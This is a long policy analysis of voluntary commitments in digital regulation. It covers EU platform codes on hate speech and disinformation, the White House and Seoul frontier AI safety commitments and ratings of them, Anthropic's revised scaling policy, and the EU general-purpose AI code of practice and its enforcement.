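KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that audits covered the hate speech code unevenly across the seven very large platforms that had signed it. TikTok's audit did not cover its commitments, and X's auditor mentioned the code but gave no opinion on any of X's commitments. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no opinion on the commitment to review and remove illegal hate speech because the Commission was already investigating Meta. Only LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube received a full set of conclusions, and only Snapchat received a positive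 opinion on reviewing notices promptly.

Auditors have good reason not to prejudge an open investigation. But this is awkward for a system that relies on audits for evidence, because the audits can reveal least about the platforms that most worry the Commission.

The disinformation code entered the audits a year later, in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Companies had published only some of those audits by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the documents do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year but did not make clear whether that was all such content on the platform. The same kind of activity count made the early reports on disinformation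 hard to interpret.

An audit does not force a company to change, either. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site. Its auditor rejected its reasons and, for the second year running, rated it non-compliant on protecting children. Only the Commission can impose a penalty based on such a finding.

### X leaves one code and stays in the other

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, was the first large platform to leave one of the codes. It had signed the strengthened disinformation code in 2022. The EU criticised its first report as "short of data", and the company withdrew in May 2023, according to The Verge Today. It stayed in the hate speech code and took part in the 2025 monitoring, where it was the only tested platform that did not attribute a significant share of notices to errors or disputes.

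The Commission opened a DSA case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its public library of adverts lacked essential data and was hard to use, and that it obstructed researchers seeking access to public data.

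These duties apply whether or not a company has signed a code, and the fine was not a penalty for leaving one. X's withdrawal from the disinformation code made little difference on adverts and research data, because the law required similar conduct anyway. The DSA contains no specific duty to work with fact-checkers, and X gave up its commitments in that area without being fined for it. A company therefore faces few consequences for leaving a code where the law has no matching rule.

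The fine came 31 months after X's withdrawal, and by then other signatories had already reduced their own commitments. Even if the Commission had wanted to make an example of a company that left, they would not have seen it before making those reductions.

Later enforcement has gone well beyond the codes. The Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It is also investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, generated of people without their consent. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information under the DSA by January 2026, 15 of which had led to investigations. Apart from X's fine, two of those investigations had ended with binding promises, TikTok's to withdraw a rewards programme and LinkedIn's to stop advertisers using sensitive personal data. None of these outcomes depended on a commitment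 in either code.

### Did the Commission coerce the companies?

Republicans in the US Congress argue that the codes were never really voluntary. In the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), they wrote that the Commission "enforced its censorship goals" through "allegedly voluntary" codes on hate speech and disinformation. They also cite a 2023 handbook in which the EU Internet Forum, another Commission initiative, advised companies on moderating lawful material such as "political satire" and "populist rhetoric".

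A year earlier, the Commission had written in its opinion on the hate speech code that public oversight should not impair the voluntary nature of codes or the freedom to decide whether to take part. It also maintains that the disinformation code fully upholds freedom of speech.

The charge has some basis, because Recital 104 allows the Commission to count an unexplained refusal against a company. When Twitter left the disinformation code, a commissioner publicly promised to scrutinise the company. The Commission invites companies to join, assesses the code and can fine them under the law that the code supports, so they would be unwise to ignore these combined roles, whatever the code's formal status.

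The events of 2025 are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that the Commission dictated what companies promised. Microsoft's services dropped more than half of their measures, and Google's search engine and YouTube dropped all of their fact-checking measures. The Commission still endorsed the code within a month. If it had been using the code to force platforms to police lawful speech, it would have had strong reason to resist the loss of the fact-checking measures.

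The disinformation code raises a more serious free-speech concern than the hate speech code because it deals largely with lawful speech. Government pressure behind it therefore needs a stronger justification, even though many of its measures concern advertising, research and transparency rather than removing content.

The evidence suggests that companies face real pressure to join a code but only weak pressure to accept any particular commitment. The Commission could partly answer the charge that the codes are coercive by explaining what counts as a good reason for staying out of one. Until it does, companies have to guess, and their safest choice is to sign and promise as little as possible. The question may soon come up again, because the European Board for Digital Services (2026) reported in November that the Commission was exploring a possible new code on online scams and fraud.

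## The White House and Seoul commitments on frontier AI

The Commission began testing compliance with the hate speech code less than five months after announcing it. By contrast, the governments that collected promises from AI companies in 2023 and 2024 appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them, so the evidence comes from academics, campaigners and the companies themselves.

### Eight promises to the White House

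Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document was three pages long, like the hate speech code. The companies said they would follow it until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

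The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any of the promises applying to it. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Some of the promises were fairly precise. Companies said they would include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and anyone can check this by reading a programme's rules. The promise on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, listed dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself, but set no standard for how much testing was enough. Companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children, but these promises are so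 vague that it is hard to say what would break them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. They scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The table gives the average score for each promise.

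| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
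| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing practices better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

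Companies scored highest on the promise to mark AI-generated audio and images, but the average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full scores. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

The worst result, for protecting model weights, is also less certain than it looks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one version and full marks in the other. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned them a point.

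### Why missing evidence does not prove a broken promise

Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero because it had not described how, and publishing the details might help someone steal them. Companies may also lack permission to disclose what they have told a government. The researchers may have missed some documents, since companies often make them hard to find or take them down.

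The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The 53% is best read as a measure of documentation, and the true compliance rate could be higher or lower.

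Still, companies that make public promises to a government can reasonably be expected to show what they did about them. Meta said that publishing facts about its models met its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Nobody had the authority to settle the question. In December 2024, 17 months after Amazon signed, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, had to write to its press office to ask about the company's progress.

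Outside monitors could test for themselves how platforms handled hate speech, but they cannot test whether an AI company restricts access to its model weights. Without access inside the companies, they can check most of the White House commitments only from what the companies choose to reveal.

### Seoul and the Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 companies. The companies repeated the White House promises almost item by item. They also made a promise that was easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

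Under the Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies are to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how they will stay below them. If they can't stay below them, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is stricter than anything in the White House document.

But each company would set its own thresholds, and the signatories had not agreed on a common definition, as Tech Monitor pointed out at the time. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why. Computer Weekly asked when the British government would push for mandatory commitments, and officials replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI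 firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

Most of the original signatories published something. The table combines the March 2025 count by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, with the later list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
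| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline mattered. xAI had only a draft that February and finished its framework in August, six months late.

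The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more signatories three days before the Paris summit. Of the later signatories, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax had not by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

A promise to publish a document by a set date worked fairly well without a monitor. Ten of the 16 companies produced the document, and anyone could see which had not. Companies that never published faced no penalty beyond bad publicity, which Mistral and Z.ai were apparently willing to accept.

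### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

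Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising when a field a few years old is compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. Their comparison between the companies is more damaging, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance (who decides and who checks the decision), where the best practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", which make it almost impossible to show that a company broke its commitment.

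The most recent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute set no fixed weights and averaged the experts' grades. No company received higher than a C+ overall. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

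Among the companies with low grades, signing the Seoul commitments was a poor predictor of the grade. Alibaba never signed and Z.ai did, yet both received a D- for their safety frameworks. Mistral received an F. None of the three has published a framework, but the experts gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

The two ratings broadly agree, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework criteria from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The panel also leans towards caution, as several members share serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.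 That may be a fair objection to parts of the index, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised.

Both ratings depend mainly on what companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute learned a little more by asking companies direct questions in its survey. OpenAI had earned full marks for information sharing in the White House study, partly because of its agreement with the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents. These findings are compatible, because a full score for information sharing doesn't guarantee that a company has such a requirement.

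### Releases that came before the safety report

Critics have also accused companies of releasing models before publishing safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that the early version was experimental and that the company was meeting its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

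The wording makes these accusations hard to prove. The Seoul text commits companies to assessing risks before deploying a model, but it sets no date for publishing the assessment. It also defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so each company decides whether a new model qualifies. Publishing an assessment late still defeats much of its purpose, because outsiders can't object before the model is released.

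At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

Public release may also be the wrong moment to measure from, because companies use new models internally first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company in the institute's index to disclose how the timing of outside testing related to internal use, so its rivals may have done the same or worse.

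### Promises that depend on rivals

The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but several companies' frameworks do. The best documented is Anthropic's, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI. Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic made the exception much broader in the second version, in October 2024, five months after making the Seoul promise. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to regulate.

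Other companies have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier commitments to pause. Stelling and colleagues had found in 2025 that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors.

A serious argument for such clauses is that a company that withholds a dangerous capability already available elsewhere loses business and may prevent very little harm. But if every company reasons this way, small increases in risk can compound. If each new model is 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the accepted level of risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

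The clauses also require companies to judge how well their rivals protect their models, although nobody has verified those protections. TikTok's promise to work with fact-checkers as long as similar platforms did the same was easier to apply, because those platforms' commitments were publicly listed. An AI company that wants to relax its safeguards can rely on its own estimate of what a competitor is doing.

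### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the chief executive and the board had approved unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

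The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

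Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which matters for any system in which a company tests itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Deleting more posts to score well in a monitoring round at least does something useful, whereas a company that convinces itself that its model lacks a dangerous capability leaves everyone worse informed.

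In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards where the costs are comparable.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might if rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepted that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

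Williams and Freund think Anthropic let that impression stand, and they understand why some people now trust it less. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. They add that Anthropic's logic implies it should push harder for regulation, since a law would solve the collective action problem. They still ended up fairly positive about the change, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break when it mattered.

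One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel was much harsher, writing that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic did not start the trend, because several companies were already measuring risk against their competitors in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause. But it may have made further retreats easier to defend.

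The case for honesty is strong, but it leaves out that a firm public promise to pause gives a company a reason to finish its safeguards early. Karnofsky himself stresses how much effort the existing protections took under the old policy. Anthropic's published goals might provide some of the same pressure, but the company sets them and grades itself on them. Outside review of its risk reports is required only when a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report.

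It is unclear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, and Anthropic no longer promises that unconditionally. But the commitments also allow approaches to "evolve" if companies publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. The two governments gave nobody the job of deciding whether a company can use a clause about approaches to remove the central promise. In the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still listed Anthropic as a signatory that had substantially implemented its framework, based on the company's own survey answer.

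Frequent revision makes the promises harder to track. Anthropic's first policy lasted 13 months. After February 2026, the company issued four more versions in under five months, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The version that took effect on 8 July keeps the separate section of recommendations for the industry and the appendix on competitors.

### What the commitments achieved

Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and twelve had them by March 2025. Some of the nine new frameworks might have appeared without the commitments, but many were published just before the deadline, so the commitments probably explain much of the increase. The frameworks also gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. In its first analysis, METR identified components that now serve as a checklist: capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on how people can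 use a model, and conditions for halting its release.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said members had shared such information, but it did not name them or say what they had disclosed.

The commitments' most lasting effect has been on law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give one to the AI Office. Legislators could regulate frameworks that already existed, which is the kind of reuse predicted by the view that voluntary codes prepare the ground for law.

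California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of fines by writing a vaguer framework, much as platforms reduced their exposure to audits by dropping commitments in January 2025. The evidence that AI companies have done this is mixed. As the American and European compliance dates approached, companies published fuller frameworks but weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic, however, uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so competition is a better explanation for its February change than fear of fines.

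## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI, the EU passed a law before it published a code. The AI Act of 2024 set the duties, and the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. A company that rejects the code still has the duties, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it for breaching them. By contrast, the platform codes were several years old when the Digital Services Act was adopted, and the White House and Seoul commitments were not backed by legislation.

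### One way to comply with the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that put such a model on the EU market under their own name. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. For models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The Act presumes a model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

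Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or who should do it, so the code supplies that detail. The European Parliament's research service describes the code as non-binding technical guidance on how providers can meet their obligations (EPRS, 2025).

Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for the code. A code should have clear objectives and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators. Signatories should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must regularly evaluate whether signatories achieve the code's objectives. On paper, this is a more complete monitoring system than either platform code had at the start.

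Article 56 also lets the Commission write common rules for all providers if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if officials find it inadequate. The threat of such rules gave companies a reason to help finish a workable text. That threat is weaker now because the power depends on a finding that the code is inadequate, and signatories who follow an adequate code badly would not obviously trigger it.

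The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity" across the Union. The EU has since deleted that power through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance, but a company demonstrates this by following the code. Under the code's own objectives, even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who chaired the work on the safety chapter presented the code as "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. The Act reserves a stronger legal effect, a presumption of conformity,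 for harmonised European standards, which are meant to replace the code once they exist.

Signing the code changes how the AI Office checks a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code. Other companies must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The law firm Bristows writes in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Commission may also reduce a company's fine because it has signed.

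### Independent authors and no indicators

Four companies negotiated the hate speech code with the Commission, and platforms and advertising associations drafted the first disinformation code. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the general-purpose AI code. It chose them partly because they had no financial interests at stake, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

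Work on the code began in July 2024. Early accounts put the number of participants at nearly 1,000, and the European Commission later counted more than 1,400, from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The process was much more open than the one that led two digital rights groups to walk out of talks on the hate speech code. Companies still had influence, because the code would have been of little use to the Commission if none of the leading developers signed it.

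The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks. The Act's duties began on 2 August, so companies had the final text for just over three weeks before they had to comply.

The code also became shorter. The third draft, from March 2025, had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk. The final version has two for all providers and 10 more for the systemic-risk group. The count can mislead, because the drafters could have merged several commitments into one without dropping content.

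The loss of performance indicators was a more important change. The third draft contained none and said that readers should not expect any in the final version. The draft said it had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting instead. Article 56 allows this because it calls for indicators only "as appropriate".

The platform record offers some support for the decision, since counts of removed posts and deleted accounts revealed little about what users saw. An AI company could similarly report running thousands of safety tests without showing how safe its model is. There is no agreed measure of a frontier model's safety, and a bad one would encourage companies to improve their scores rather than the safety of their models.

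But the code could have asked companies to publish a few simple indicators, such as how many days passed between releasing a model and sending the AI Office its safety report, or what share of their models outside experts had tested. These figures would show whether companies do what they promised, on the same scale for each company, though they would not measure safety. Without them, the AI Office has to judge each company from long documents, and outsiders have no trend to follow.

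### From a safety promise to evidence

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form in which companies describe how they built a model, what data they used and how others may use it. The form recommends limits of 400 words or fewer for many answers, so the AI Office evidently wants summaries. The copyright chapter sets out what a company's copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

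Suppose a company is developing a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks, one of the risks the safety chapter covers. The company first writes a safety framework, much like those the Seoul signatories promised. The framework defines risk tiers in advance and describes the safeguards the company will need at each tier. The company must then give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it.

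The company next estimates how much the model could help an attacker and compares that estimate with its risk tiers before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must also test the model. After release, the company must keep monitoring for new risks and report serious incidents.

The company puts the results in a model report and gives it to the AI Office around the time of release. The report covers what the company tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead. The AI Office now has the job of reading a company's evidence that it followed its framework for a particular model. Nobody had that job under the Seoul commitments, though outsiders could check whether a framework existed.

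Companies still set their own risk tiers, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but they must now justify them to the AI Office, which can object if one company tolerates far more risk than another. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does, because the public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish only a summary of their framework and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. They do not have to publish the transparency form, and Bristows notes that the code only encourages them to consider publishing parts of the form.

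Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model could help an attacker might help attackers, and a company that expects publication may write a less candid report. But the summaries could leave outside researchers without enough evidence to test a company's claims, and the studies of the White House and Seoul commitments relied almost entirely on published documents.

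Commitment 8 of the code addresses the weak governance that Stelling and colleagues had found in the published frameworks. It requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. The company must describe these arrangements in its framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

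Even this fairly concrete commitment needed further explanation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, appeared in late October, more than a year after the code. It concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, because it finds that this most needs clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist may be more useful to an outside evaluator than the commitment itself, since it turns a general duty into items that a company either has or lacks.

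### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the code, and listed xAI separately because xAI had accepted only the safety chapter.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others | By following the code |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
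| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | By other means for every duty that applies to them |

Many of the 13 others are smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The safety chapter is optional for a company that neither develops a model with systemic risk nor intends to, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how many companies follow the chapter.

Eight of the 16 original Seoul signatories have signed the code, and a ninth, xAI, has signed part of it. Some of the others may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU. Mistral signed the code, but in June 2026 it still had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. If Mistral offers a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should by now have a framework that the company has not made public.

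xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It said it supported AI safety but objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The code makes this kind of selection more costly than the disinformation code did. Platforms could drop single measures from a list of 128, whereas an AI company that objects to one copyright measure has to give up the benefits of the whole chapter.

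Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The European Commission says the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. This is legally correct, since a company can comply with the Act in other ways. But the AI Office may ask a company that refuses the code to compare its own measures with those in the code. If the code does go beyond the Act, Meta could still have to explain why it does less than the code recommends.

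Meta had accepted the White House and Seoul commitments and published a framework under the latter, but it refused to sign the EU code, the first set of frontier AI commitments that a regulator could use in a legal case. The platforms had behaved similarly in January 2025, when they cut their disinformation commitments before auditors could test them. But most of the leading American developers signed the AI code in full, even though they knew that enforcement would follow a year later. Two plausible reasons are that signatories receive special treatment and that the biggest of them already had frameworks.

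Signatories can still leave at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each updated version, so each revision will give companies a chance to drop out.

### A year of private dialogue

The Act's duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office offered to treat signatories that did not fully implement the code at once as acting in good faith, and to help them comply. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

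The Commission's two descriptions of this policy differ slightly. In one, the AI Office "will not" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. In the *General FAQ*, it "will not necessarily" do so, which leaves room to criticise a company that makes no effort. The FAQ gives cybersecurity as an example of a measure that takes time, and in the study of the White House commitments, companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights.

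The AI Office also held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers to improve how they assess and reduce risk. It called these dialogues "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and said it would intensify them after August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, calls the AI Office's approach in that period "very cooperative".

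The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to help companies apply the code consistently. The disinformation code has a similar body, but fact-checkers and civil society organisations could sign that code and join the discussion. Only providers of general-purpose models can sign the AI code, so its taskforce brings together the regulator and the companies it supervises, without signatories whose job is to criticise those companies.

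Private talks suit some of the topics the code covers. A company is more likely to admit a security weakness in a closed meeting than on a public website, and the AI Office needed to learn how frontier developers work before it could enforce rules on them. If codes succeed by building knowledge, this year of private talks was useful.

The code has produced very little that outsiders can check. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the code, but it has not supported this with results for each company. Article 56 requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate, but not its evaluations of how well signatories perform. Outsiders could recalculate the published hate speech figures and design their own tests, but they have nothing similar for the AI code.

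Companies can fill the gap with their own accounts. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work followed the code. Such a statement shows what the company says it does. Its weakness as evidence of compliance is that the company chose what to include, as the platforms did in their reports on disinformation.

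### New powers and 36 evaluators

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, which is half the maximum under the DSA.

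Detailed rules for inspections took effect eight days later. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can request at least as much access as the company's own employees have. Outside researchers had much less access under the White House commitments and could not check whether a company protected its weights.

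The Commission can make a company switch off any logging that would show the company what the Commission does with a model. The company will still know that its model is being evaluated, because it receives a formal demand for access, but it will find it harder to learn the evaluators' questions and prepare for the next test. Monitoring under the EU's hate speech code for platforms had no equivalent protection, and several organisations suspected that platforms recognised their reports.

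Under the other rule, the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the test and must consider whether they have had a contract with an AI provider in the previous twelve months. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission decides. Platforms have more control under the revised hate speech code, where they make the final decision on which organisations monitor them.

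The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can alert the Commission to a risk by simple majority, which allows the AI Office to use its powers.

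Employees of AI companies may be as valuable to regulators as outside evaluators, because they may know that a company skipped a test or ignored its framework, which an evaluator could easily miss. The AI Office has a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

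The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It asked all recipients about their general duties and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests five days later. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business news site, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish a full list. The AI Office has 36 evaluators, roughly one for each company it questioned.

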